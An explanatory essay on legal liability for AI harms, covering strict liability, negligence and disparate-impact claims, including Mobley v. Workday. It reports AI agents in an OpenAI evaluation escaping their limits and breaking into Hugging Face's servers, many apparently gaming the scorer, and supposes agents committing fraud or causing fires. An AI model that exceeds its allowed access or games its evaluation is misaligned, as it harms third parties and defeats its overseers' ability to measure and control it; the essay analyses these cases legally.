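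One response is that a business that cannot pay for the damage it does should close. An English judge said much the same in 1880 about the owner of a dangerous machine. Ramakrishnan answers that liability has probably driven useful vaccines off the market. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) offers a better response, which is to keep strict liability and subsidise the kinds of AI development that benefit other people. But a general grant would not change the developer's incentives in the medicine example, because the developer would receive it whether or not the model answered. Only a payment tied to that kind of answer would help, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could run such a scheme across everything a general-purpose model does.

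This objection is strongest when a person misuses a good answer and much weaker when an agent commits the wrong itself, since the public gains nothing from identity theft. Ramakrishnan accepts that his objection would largely not apply to a carefully drawn strict liability rule for such clear malfunctions, though he would rather let juries infer carelessness from the malfunction.

A narrower proposal would limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan sees no clear boundary around such capabilities. A model that can attack a power grid by itself might qualify, but it is harder to say whether one that finds flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code, would too. He thinks a court could distinguish these models only by asking how much risk each creates and what justifies releasing it, which is what it would ask in a negligence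 case.

Existing doctrine creates further obstacles. Courts have generally refused to treat selling a dangerous item as abnormally dangerous when the danger comes from how buyers use it, as with guns. Ramakrishnan also expects dangerous capabilities to become common as more developers catch up, which would rule out strict liability under the 2010 test. This second obstacle seems less certain. Many companies use explosives, but blasting still counts as uncommon because most people never do it. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, even if millions of people use one.

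The law professor Ryan Calo said in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. His condition matches the last of the six factors in the 1977 test. Calo thinks negligence liability can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

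A legislature could adopt the rule without waiting for the courts. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) sets out a model bill that would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophes, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Users and deployers would be exempt, and developers could not use contracts to pass the cost to them. Much of the objection about medicine doses would not apply, because ordinary misuse would rarely reach these thresholds. But the bill is not wholly strict, because a developer that publishes a model's weights would be liable for later uses of the model only if the catastrophe was reasonably foreseeable.

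### Whether release can itself be careless

Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence law does consider the decision to release a model. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. In a 1951 English case about a ball hit out of a cricket ground, Lord Reid said that if nobody could play cricket there without creating a substantial risk, nobody should play it there at all. On this view, a developer that argues nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behaviour admits that it released something it could not control. A jury might well award punitive damages. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had tried this defence. When the family of Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the teenager's suicide, the company replied that it had tested the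 model thoroughly.

These cases show that courts can find a release negligent, but Weil predicts that they usually won't. Judges do sometimes rule that merely making a product cannot be negligent, and no AI case has settled the point. Ramakrishnan is probably right about the worst releases, because people don't accept a model that steals as readily as they accept a driver who takes the scenic route.

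But negligence still does not cover harm from reasonable releases. If a developer tests a model well, finds a small risk, and releases it because the benefits are much larger, it has not been careless. If the harm then occurs, the victim bears the loss under negligence and the developer bears it under strict liability. Ramakrishnan's cases do not remove that difference, which he defends by pointing to the benefits that developers cannot charge for, but a victim may have received none of those benefits.

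### What counts as a careless agent

Vicarious liability requires a wrong by the agent, which is easy to identify when the agent does something that would be a deliberate tort if a human did it. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an agent that hires a hitman. In his view, an agent that pursues goals can have intentions in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious.

Negligence is harder to judge, because a court needs something to compare the agent with. It could compare a diagnostic model's error rate with that of competent doctors. But if nearly all competent doctors come to use that model, its error rate becomes theirs, and by this test the model can never count as negligent, however many patients it harms. A general assistant that runs a house and accidentally burns it down has no obvious human counterpart. A court could compare it with other AI agents, but would have to decide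 which ones, since they differ in their underlying models, surrounding software and computing power.

The comparison can also distract from what the developer did. Suppose that a suicidal user confides in one chatbot and a week later asks a different chatbot on the same website about tall buildings nearby. The second chatbot had no information about the first conversation, so its answer would not count as careless, and the developer would have less vicarious liability than if the user had returned to the first chatbot. Yet the developer could have built one monitoring system for both. Ramakrishnan also describes an odd incentive for a developer that is liable for its model's carelessness. The developer has some reason to train the model to refuse suspicious requests rather than check users' identities before giving them access to a dangerous capability, even though the checks may work better.

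These are good objections to using vicarious liability for accidents, but they are much weaker when an agent defrauds people or breaks into computers, because a court can then compare its conduct with an existing tort. Ramakrishnan points out that vicarious liability for fraud would also help victims who might otherwise recover nothing from a plainly careless developer, since negligence law generally gives no remedy for purely financial loss between strangers. It would not cover a testing firm or data supplier whose carelessness had contributed. Ramakrishnan would instead extend negligence law so that developers had a duty to guard against such behaviour.

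### The Hugging Face incident under strict liability

Hugging Face has demanded $100 million from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, and under strict liability it would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, calls the incident a perfect example of an abnormally dangerous activity, but concedes that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of physical injury or property damage. Hugging Face lost data, credentials and staff time. The legal test also concerns danger that remains when everyone is careful, and because OpenAI had switched off safeguards, the break-in is better evidence of carelessness than of such a danger. OpenAI may have supplied better evidence in its response to California's lawsuit, which described the problem as one that "every major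 AI lab" faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). If careful laboratories also lose control of their agents, the case for strict liability is stronger. Vicarious liability would depend on whose purpose the agents served. They were working on a task that OpenAI had set, but many were apparently trying to get unearned answers past the scorer, which defeated the purpose of the evaluation. A court could compare them to a salesman who lies to meet a target, in which case the employer usually pays, or to an employee who cheats on the company's own exam. The Future of Life Institute's bill would probably not apply, because the demand is a tenth of its threshold for property damage.

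### When the developer cannot pay

OpenAI could pay $100 million in damages, but strict liability gives developers much less reason to be careful when the harm is larger than everything they own. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion of harm. The chance of that harm is 2% if the developer does nothing, and it can buy one of three safety regimes to reduce the chance.

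| Safety regime | Price | Chance of disaster | Expected cost to the developer | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4,000 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Both cost columns include the price of the regime plus the expected loss from a disaster. For the developer, that loss is the chance of disaster multiplied by $5 billion, the most the developer can lose. For society, it is the same chance multiplied by the full $200 billion. A developer that cares only about its average profit will buy the basic regime, because upgrading to the advanced one would cost $40 million more and reduce its expected loss by only $25 million. Society, however, would be $1.61 billion better off with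 the comprehensive regime than with the basic one.

The same problem weakens the developer's incentive to limit how bad a disaster could be. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a company worth less than a trillion dollars can choose between two ways of releasing a model. One creates a 1% chance of a trillion dollars of damage, while the other is more profitable but creates a 1% chance of five trillion. Either disaster would bankrupt the company, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release.

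**Minimum assets.** A law could forbid companies to release such a model unless they had enough assets for liability to motivate them to take care. In the $200 billion example, the developer would choose the advanced regime once it had more than $8 billion at stake, and the comprehensive one above $37.5 billion. It would not need the full $200 billion, because the comprehensive regime costs much less than the harm it prevents. However, the rule would shut out smaller developers, and a large company could try to avoid it by running the project through a subsidiary with little money, unless the law also covered the parent company.

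The developer would not choose to buy a $10 billion policy against this disaster, because the disaster would bankrupt it with or without the policy. Only the victims would benefit, so the law would have to make the insurance compulsory. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes this, and Weil said in a later talk at the Berkman Klein Center that the cover should increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

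If the insurer can see which regime the developer uses and charges accordingly, a $10 billion policy and the developer's own assets together put $15 billion at stake, enough to make the advanced regime the cheapest choice. Making the comprehensive regime the cheapest would take $32.5 billion of cover, more than three times what Weil says insurers usually offer. The premium must also fall when the developer becomes safer, but nobody has the accident records to distinguish a 0.5% risk from a 0.1% risk. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay by the policy writer Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional, suggests that collective insurance like the nuclear industry's may eventually help. A pool could provide more cover, but if its members split the cost equally, each would gain little from improving its own safety.

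**Punitive damages after a near miss.** Weil's proposal can also be applied to these numbers. The developer could never pay $195 billion of the harm, and at a 1% risk the expected value of that unpaid part is $1.95 billion. If a smaller accident were certain to happen first, a court could award that amount and the developer could pay it. The comprehensive regime would reduce the award to $195 million, so it would easily be worth buying. But if the chance of a smaller accident happening first were only one in ten, the award would have to be $19.5 billion to have the same effect on average, and the developer again could not pay it.

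Ramakrishnan thinks negligence works better near insolvency because a careful developer can escape liability altogether. His example supports this only in part. If courts treat the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer can spend $50 million on it and owe nothing, which is less than the $60 million expected cost of the basic regime. To choose the advanced regime, it would need to be more than 60% confident that courts would find it careful. But if courts require the comprehensive regime, the developer will buy the basic one, because the comprehensive regime's $200 million cost is more than it expects to lose by taking no precautions at all. In this example, courts would therefore get less safety by requiring the comprehensive regime, which is best for society, than by accepting the advanced one, which is second best.

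Under negligence, the developer needs $30 billion in assets, rather than $37.5 billion, before it will choose the comprehensive regime, so negligence would work better with compulsory insurance or minimum assets than alone. For a company with only $5 billion and no insurance, a regulator would have to require the comprehensive regime before release. Ramakrishnan wants regulation before release, with government bodies or neutral experts checking that developers investigate and reduce their risks. Weil doubts that governments know which precautions would make a model safe. He told Filan that he could accept such rules as long as they did not prevent victims from suing.

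## Disparate impact as liability for unequal results

Disparate impact law, like strict liability, starts from results, but it lets the defendant justify the practice that produced them. American courts apply it mainly to jobs, housing and credit, where companies increasingly use AI to choose among applicants.

### From Griggs to the Civil Rights Act of 1991

The Supreme Court established the rule in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). Until 1965, Duke Power's generating station in Draper, North Carolina, employed Black workers only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other departments. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans job discrimination on grounds including race and sex, took effect on 2 July 1965. That day, the company began requiring new employees outside the Labor Department to pass two aptitude tests as well as hold a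 high school diploma. White and Black workers faced the same requirements, but 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In another case, 58% of white candidates passed a set of tests that included these two, compared with 6% of Black candidates.

Duke Power lost in the Supreme Court even though the lower courts had found no intention to discriminate and the company was paying two-thirds of the tuition for workers who wanted to finish high school. The Court held that Congress had aimed Title VII at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation", and that an employer must show that a requirement which excludes more Black workers relates to the job. Duke Power had never properly studied whether its requirements predicted good work, and employees who met neither requirement were performing well.

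Congress wrote the disparate impact rule into Title VII in 1991, after a 1989 ruling made disparate impact claims harder to win. A claim now has three steps.

1. The claimant identifies a particular practice and shows that it causes a significantly worse result for a protected group.
2. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer's needs with a less unequal result, if the employer refuses to adopt it.

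The 1991 Act also lets a court treat a whole decision process as one practice when nobody can separate its parts. This helps a claimant who cannot tell which feature of a model caused the result.

The other main kind of discrimination claim, disparate treatment, requires intent, not just knowledge of the effect. An employer that uses a test knowing it will exclude more women has not committed disparate treatment unless it wanted that result or treated women differently because of their sex. Title VII allows punitive damages and compensation for distress only for intentional discrimination. A claimant who proves disparate impact can recover lost pay and get a court order changing the practice.

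### A hiring agent that advances fewer women

Suppose an employer uses an agent to read applications for a customer support job and decide who gets an interview. The agent advances 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Nobody told the agent to consider sex, and the applications do not mention it.

The women's rate divided by the men's is 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, and other agencies adopted a guideline that a ratio below four-fifths generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The agent would have reached four-fifths by advancing 48 women.

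The guideline is only a rule of thumb because it ignores the number of applicants. If the agent were equally likely to advance men and women, a gap as large as 60 to 40 would appear by chance about one time in 200. If it had advanced six of ten men and four of ten women, the ratio would be the same, but the gap could easily be luck. With 10,000 applicants of each sex, rates of 60% and 55% would satisfy the guideline even though chance could not plausibly explain the difference. Courts therefore usually also consider statistical significance.

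The employer must now justify using the agent. Suppose the agent learned from past employees' records to favour applicants without gaps in their work history, which hurts women who took time off to raise children. If the employer finds that recent hires with higher scores from the agent went on to resolve more complaints, that would probably be enough to justify its use. The claimant could still object that supervisors' ratings were biased, or that the employer has no performance data on the people the agent rejected.

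At the third step, the claimant's expert retrains the model without the work-history gaps and adds a short exercise in answering a customer. The new version advances 53 men and 47 women, a ratio of 0.89, and predicts performance just as well. If the employer still refuses to switch, it should lose. But the statute is unclear on whether an employer has "refused" an alternative it first heard about from an expert witness.

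### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Claimants have rarely won at the third step, partly because designing and validating a new aptitude test is slow and expensive. Machine learning makes alternatives much cheaper to develop. Two models can make the same number of mistakes but about different people, so a developer can train hundreds of versions with different inputs, weightings or random starting points, discard those that predict job performance noticeably worse, and compare the selection rates of the rest. Emily Black and colleagues argued in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that companies should have a duty to make a reasonable search of this kind, because they have the data, which claimants usually lack.

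If a developer compares several hundred versions on the same 200 applicants, the version with the best ratio may have got it by chance, so the developer needs to check that version on new applicants. The developer must also narrow the gap with a version that scores everybody in the same way, because the 1991 Act forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs according to race or sex.

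### Bias that nobody intended

The best argument for disparate impact liability is that models can reproduce discrimination without anyone intending it. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst explained how in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016). If a developer chooses to have a hiring model predict how long employees will stay, and women left because managers treated them badly, the model will learn to rate women lower. Training it on managers' biased ratings can have the same effect. The training data may also include too few members of a group for the model to assess them accurately, and a postcode or college can act as a proxy for race even when the developer has removed race from the data.

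A rule that required intent would miss nearly all of this. An effects-based rule also avoids much of the difficulty Bathaee saw in black boxes, because the claimant can compare a model's selection rates across groups without explaining how it reached each decision.

Barocas and Selbst were less confident about the second step. A hiring model is built to find patterns that predict success at work, so an employer can often show that it does. If the measure of success is biased, a model that reproduces the bias will look accurate. The third step is therefore more important for AI than it was for aptitude tests, because a claimant may have little chance of proving that a predictive model is unrelated to the job.

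### Quotas and blame

The main objection is that employers will protect themselves by hiring by quota. President Trump's executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025) argues that the rule all but forces businesses to "consider race and engage in racial balancing". It says employers face a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination.

That overstates the burden, because an employer can keep a test with very unequal results if the test measures what the job requires and nobody can offer a suitable alternative. The Court in *Griggs* said that Congress had not told employers to prefer less qualified minority applicants. But the objection is plausible as a prediction of how nervous employers will behave. Properly studying whether a model predicts performance costs money, while choosing a version with a ratio of 0.81 costs little and is hard for outsiders to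 notice, so an employer might choose that version even when it is worse at finding good staff.

Employers can also be liable for what they do to avoid unequal results. New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates, and in 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that this was intentional discrimination. The city needed strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact case if it had used the results, and did not have it. A developer that compares models before anyone has applied seems safer, because it takes no result away from anybody, but courts have not settled whether it may choose a model partly because of how its results differ by race.

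Critics also object to liability without blame, since an employer that bought a respected product in good faith could owe lost pay to hundreds of applicants. The rule is less harsh than it appears. The employer owes no punitive damages, and it loses only if it cannot justify the product or refuses a better one, so the court is judging the employer's own choice of tool.

### Mobley v. Workday and the responsible party

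Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday rather than the employers that had rejected him. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and was rejected every time. One rejection came at 1.50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard that closely matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor.

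Title VII and the federal age and disability discrimination laws apply to employers, and they define "employer" to include an employer's agent. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in Northern California ruled that Workday could be such an agent because its customers had allegedly delegated to it the traditional task of rejecting applicants. She distinguished Workday from a company whose spreadsheet an employer uses to filter out everyone over forty, since the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. The possible agent was Workday the company, so she did not have to decide whether software can act on someone's behalf.

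She also considered a case in which a software company knows that its product rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, but its customers do not know. Workday's lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer would require the employer to know. If only employers could be liable, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination in that case.

The same ruling shows how much the choice of rule matters. Mobley argued that Workday knew its tools had unequal effects. Judge Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because knowledge was not enough to show intent, but she allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed. She found it plausible that the software was responsible, given his complete lack of success across many industries, the timing of the rejections and his allegations about biased training data.

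In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants over forty to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have. In June 2026 she let claims under California law go ahead. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports her view that Workday is directly liable under that law for what it does on employers' behalf. The claimants therefore do not have to prove that each customer discriminated.

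The age claim has a separate weakness. Workday argues that the federal age law protects employees, but not job applicants, from disparate impact, and two federal appeals courts have agreed, according to HR Dive. Judge Lin disagrees, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal this point immediately, according to Law360's timeline of the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. An appeals court could still overturn her ruling.

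For now, the claimants' bigger problem is getting the evidence they need for the first step, which is selection rates for different groups. In May 2026 another judge ruled that Workday could keep its bias-testing data secret because its lawyers had selected the data and used the tests to give legal advice. Maatman and colleagues add that the judge would not order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data, since Workday had no legal right to demand it from them. The claimants did obtain Workday's reports on its own workforce, because the company uses the same tools to hire.

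On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to stop the applicants from suing as a group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the 15,000 applicants, and that their expert did not analyse age because the available data did not include it. It also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

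That last point proves little by itself, since most job applications end in rejection or silence. A useful comparison would measure the gap in outcomes between older and younger applicants at both groups of employers. If the gap were much larger where the features were on, the software would be a likely cause. Judge Lin will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

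### Federal retreat and state law

The April 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. That September, the EEOC ordered its staff to close all such investigations. One of them concerned Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver who alleged that high quotas forced drivers to skip bathroom breaks and that this hurt women more. She sued the EEOC, but a judge ruled in November 2025 that she had no standing to challenge its decision and suggested that she sue Amazon herself.

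Other agencies followed in 2026. The Education Department withdrew its disparate impact rule in July. In August the Federal Trade Commission also gave up such cases, saying they exceeded its authority and effectively made companies take race into account, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The EEOC (2026) has proposed to stop collecting annual reports on the race and sex of employers' workforces. Mobley's lawyers obtained such reports from Workday. The EEOC also plans to withdraw its interpretation of the 1978 guidelines, which contain the four-fifths test. The National Law Review reports that the agency's timetable projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027.

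These changes do not repeal the 1991 Act, so private claimants can still sue, and courts can still use the four-fifths ratio as a rule of thumb. But a rejected applicant usually doesn't know how others fared. Investigators who can demand an employer's records can find a pattern that no single applicant would notice, so losing those investigators may matter more in hiring than in fields where victims know they have been harmed.

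Some states have moved the other way. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, whatever its purpose. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that Connecticut's SB 5, in force since October 2026, prevents employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim. This rule resembles California's ban on the defence that an AI system acted autonomously, but applies specifically to discrimination.

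New York City instead requires employers to publish yearly independent audits of automated hiring tools, including selection ratios by race and sex. It sets no minimum ratio, but the published figures could help a claimant with the first step. Penalties for a breach can reach $1,500 a day, but a state audit in December 2025 criticised the city's enforcement. The state rules may also face a federal challenge, because the executive order told the Attorney General to look for grounds on which federal law might override them.

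### Using the method for other harms

A legislature could apply the steps of a disparate impact claim to fraud, hacking or high prices caused by AI agents. A claimant would show that an agent causes some harm unusually often, the developer would have to justify the design, and the claimant could respond by proposing a safer design. This would help victims who can see a pattern in the results but cannot find out what the developer knew.

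"Unusually often" requires a comparison group. A hiring case already has one, because men and women apply for the same job and the same agent judges them. When a purchasing agent defrauds someone, there is no obvious comparison group, so a court would have to choose one.

| Compare the agent with | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| People doing the same task | Courts already know what to expect of people | Some tasks have no human equivalent, and agents act on a much larger scale |
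| Competing agents | They do similar work under similar conditions | If all of them share a flaw, none will stand out |
| An earlier version | The developer and many of the users are the same | Users may give the newer version harder tasks |
| The same agent with an added safeguard | The comparison isolates one design choice | Usually only the developer can run it |

The rates must also cover similar tasks. If one agent has 40 fraud complaints per million purchases and its competitor has 10, the whole difference may come from what customers buy. They may use the first agent mainly for second-hand goods, where disputes are common.

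The last comparison in the table is the most informative because it avoids this problem. OpenAI made a similar comparison after the Hugging Face incident, when it tested a model with and without ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A large difference would satisfy the first and third steps together, since the safer version is both the comparison group and the alternative. It would also make the claim resemble a product liability claim, where courts often ask for a reasonable alternative design.

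The method suits pricing agents well. With evidence like Assad's from German petrol stations, the two shops' customers could have a claim without proving an agreement. The method would also treat the honest market maker in Nandi's experiment more fairly than a ban on suspicious trading patterns would, because a firm could explain why it cancels many orders.

Disparate-impact liability works much less well for rare disasters. A single break-in does not establish a rate, and waiting for enough break-ins to measure one would allow the harm that liability is meant to prevent. The second step also becomes harder to define. An employer can show that a test measures a skill the job requires, but a developer cannot argue that its business requires some fraud. It would have to argue that further precautions would cost more than the harm they prevented, which is a negligence defence with the burden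 of proof reversed.

In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane proposes that courts presume that AI behaves less predictably than people and is unsuitable for decisions with a significant possibility of harm. These presumptions would apply without any count of past harms. Developers could rebut them by publishing full analyses of a model's behaviour, with independent tests on realistic uses and data that outsiders can check. In hiring cases, this would help claimants in Mobley's position, because a company that kept its bias tests secret could not use them in its defence. But developers whose agents had caused no more harm than people do would also bear the burden of rebuttal, so the case for the proposal depends on whether they can produce the evidence at a reasonable cost.

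## Negligence as liability for careless design, testing and oversight

In an ordinary negligence case, the claimant has to prove that a developer, deployer or user took too little care, whereas Rane's presumptions would make developers prove that their agents are safe enough to use.

### The case for an objective standard

An objective standard compares what the defendant did with what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the defendant was thinking. Ayres and Balkin argue that the law uses more lenient tests mainly to protect human liberty. In 2023, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that to convict someone of making online threats, a state must prove that they had some understanding that their words were threatening. The Court accepted that some real threats would go unpunished, because a harsher rule would deter people from lawful speech.

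A program has no liberty to protect, and lawsuits do not deter it. Ayres and Balkin would therefore judge the people behind an AI agent by the care they took in designing, training and using it, even where a human wrongdoer would be liable only for acting recklessly, knowingly or purposely. They also think that giving a job to an AI agent instead of an employee should not reduce anyone's duty of care.

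The weak point is that fear of liability can still affect the people who pay the damages, even if it cannot affect the program. A market maker that fears a lawsuit whenever its agent cancels an order may give up some honest trading. Ayres and Balkin consider a similar objection, based on the public's interest in receiving information, and reply that the law does not excuse a reckless liar just because readers wanted to hear the lie. That reply works for wrongful conduct but not for honest trading. A better reply is that a court must count the value of honest trading when it decides what was reasonable.

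Ramakrishnan makes a more practical argument. He thinks courts can ask what an AI developer tested, what it found and why it went ahead, without explaining the AI's internal computations. In a case about a dangerous car, a court already looks at the manufacturer's policies, its decision to sell and that car model's accident record. Courts also handle cases about badly trained employees without examining the employees' brains.

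Negligence also covers what a developer does before it sells anything. Florida's Supreme Court held in 2008 that anyone who keeps anthrax must take care to stop others from stealing it and using it to kill. A developer could owe a similar duty over a dangerous model it has never released. OpenAI was running an internal test when its agents broke into Hugging Face, so a rule limited to products on the market might not have covered the break-in.

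### Weighing a test against the harm it would prevent

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while the man in charge of it was ashore. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula, failing to take a precaution is careless if its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Judges usually tell juries only to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, but the formula is useful for setting out the argument.

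*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that controls the appliances in a house. It switches on the electric stove while the resident is asleep, starting a fire that badly burns the resident. Suppose the developer had considered testing the agent on thousands of simulated nights but decided not to. The test would have cost $3 million, including the cost of delaying the launch, and would have had a 60% chance of finding a flaw of this kind if there was one. At the time, a careful developer would have estimated a 10% chance that the agent had such a flaw. If it did, the flaw would probably have caused 20 fires before anyone corrected it, at a cost of $2 million each.

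The expected loss is 10% of $40 million, or $4 million. The evaluation would have missed four flaws in ten, so on average it would have prevented only $2.4 million of that loss. This is less than the evaluation costs, so skipping it was reasonable on these figures. P in Hand's formula has to be the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability of harm. Using the full 10% would make skipping the evaluation look negligent, because $4 million is more than the evaluation costs.

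But the claimant can choose which missing precaution to complain about, such as a quicker test that might cost $500,000 and find 30% of such flaws. Warning signs also change the calculation. If the agent had switched on an oven unasked during an early trial, a careful developer might have put the chance of a flaw at 40%.

| Skipped test | Cost | Chance of a flaw | Chance the test finds it | Harm prevented on average | Careless to skip? |
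|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, no warning signs | $3 million | 10% | 60% | $2.4 million | No |
| Quick, no warning signs | $0.5 million | 10% | 30% | $1.2 million | Yes |
| Full, after the oven incident | $3 million | 40% | 60% | $9.6 million | Yes |

These figures assume the developer would have fixed any flaw it found. In a real case, the two sides would dispute every number except perhaps the cost, and the jury would have to estimate a probability after the fire had happened.

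The formula includes other people's losses in full, even when the defendant could never pay for them. It would therefore require the comprehensive safety regime in Ramakrishnan's example of a $200 billion disaster.

Abungu cites the legal scholar Gregory Keating, who argues that people should reduce the risk of physical injury as far as they reasonably can, because a serious injury takes away someone's ability to run their own life. On that view, a developer may not stop spending on safety just because the next precaution costs more than it saves, and skipping the full evaluation might be careless even without a warning sign.

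### Behaviour that nobody predicted

The developer's most natural defence is that nobody could have expected the agent to light the stove. This argument can defeat a negligence claim at three points. A judge may decide that the developer owed no duty because the danger was unforeseeable. A jury may find that the developer behaved reasonably given the risks it could foresee, or that the injury was too different from those risks for the developer to be responsible, which lawyers call a lack of proximate cause.

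The judge's decision about whether a duty exists matters most because it can end the case before a jury hears it. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928), a railway guard caused a passenger to drop a package that turned out to contain fireworks, and the explosion injured a woman some distance away. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen danger to her. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin have since stopped considering foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists. Most other states still consider it, and most of their courts ask whether the claimant's particular injury was foreseeable, rather than injuries of that general type.

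Whether the harm was foreseeable then depends on how broadly the judge describes it. A developer can easily foresee that an agent controlling a stove might start a fire, but would find it much harder to foresee that the agent would misread a calendar entry and start cooking breakfast at three in the morning. Abungu wants judges to use the broader description when they decide on duty, and to accept as foreseeable that autonomous agents may physically injure people through misuse, malfunction or misalignment (pursuing goals that their makers did not intend). A careful developer could still win, because the jury would look at the details.

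This would bring the law on duty closer to the way juries already judge carelessness. Suppose two friends drive home equally drunk, and one hits a mailbox while the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because both created the same range of dangers.

Abungu justifies the change by arguing that developers choose to make their agents unpredictable. They could use simple decision trees, whose reasoning anyone can follow, but prefer large neural networks because these perform better. They could write a rule for each situation, but instead set a goal and let the model learn how to reach it. On this view, it would be unfair for a developer to escape liability because of unpredictability it chose. Abungu anticipates the reply that developers spend heavily on interpretability, and answers that they usually treat it as secondary to performance.

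The argument shows convincingly that a developer should expect surprises, which is enough to establish a duty, but it is much weaker evidence that the developer was careless. A decision tree cannot run a household, so the alternative was often not to build the agent at all, and a jury would have to consider how much the agent benefits the people who use it. Spending on interpretability should count when the jury decides whether the developer was careless, since otherwise a developer that tried hard to understand its model would be no better off than one that did not try.

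*Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors* proposes basing liability on why the AI failed, which would require developers to keep track of how they built the system. That would be good practice, but current interpretability methods often cannot establish why an AI failed.

OpenAI would find it hard to argue that the July break-in was unforeseeable. Agents had already escaped their limits in May and early July, and breaking into another company's servers was a more serious version of the same behaviour. So Hugging Face might not need Abungu's more generous rule, which covers only personal injury anyway.

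### Reasonable testing in a changing field

A jury should judge a developer by what it knew or should have known at the time. In AI, that knowledge can change within months, and there may be no settled practice to compare the developer with. Even where there is one, following it is not a complete defence. In 1932 Hand's court found a tugboat owner at fault after two tugs without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court reasoned that radios were cheap and that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

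OpenAI responded publicly to California's lawsuit by saying that every major AI lab faces this problem. This is therefore a weak defence to negligence, and it may even help the claimant, because labs should know that agents can escape if it happens to all of them.

Competitors' practices are still useful evidence. A developer would struggle to argue that a test was impractical if another developer already runs it. A developer's own documents can also be evidence against it. California and New York now require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which in California include a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A developer that skips a step in its own published procedure would struggle to claim that it had never thought of the precaution, although skipping the step does not automatically make it negligent.

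The strongest evidence of carelessness in the July incident is that OpenAI did not run monitoring software it already had, which would have added little cost. OpenAI removed restrictions on the agents because it wanted to measure the models' full capability. That does not explain why it failed to monitor them, since software that only raises an alarm would not have made them less capable.

Ayres and Balkin would also require designers to keep updating their systems after release as new problems emerge. A developer that sold a trading agent before Byrd's spoofing experiment, for example, might have had to test the agent for spoofing afterwards.

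### Whether the missing test would have helped

The claimant must also prove that the developer's carelessness caused the injury, which is often the hardest part. In the stove example, if there was no warning sign, the developer was careless only in skipping the quick test. That test had only a 30% chance of finding the flaw, so the fire would probably have happened anyway. The full evaluation would probably have found the flaw, but skipping it was not careless. The claimant therefore loses even though the developer was negligent, which is one of Weil's reasons for preferring strict liability.

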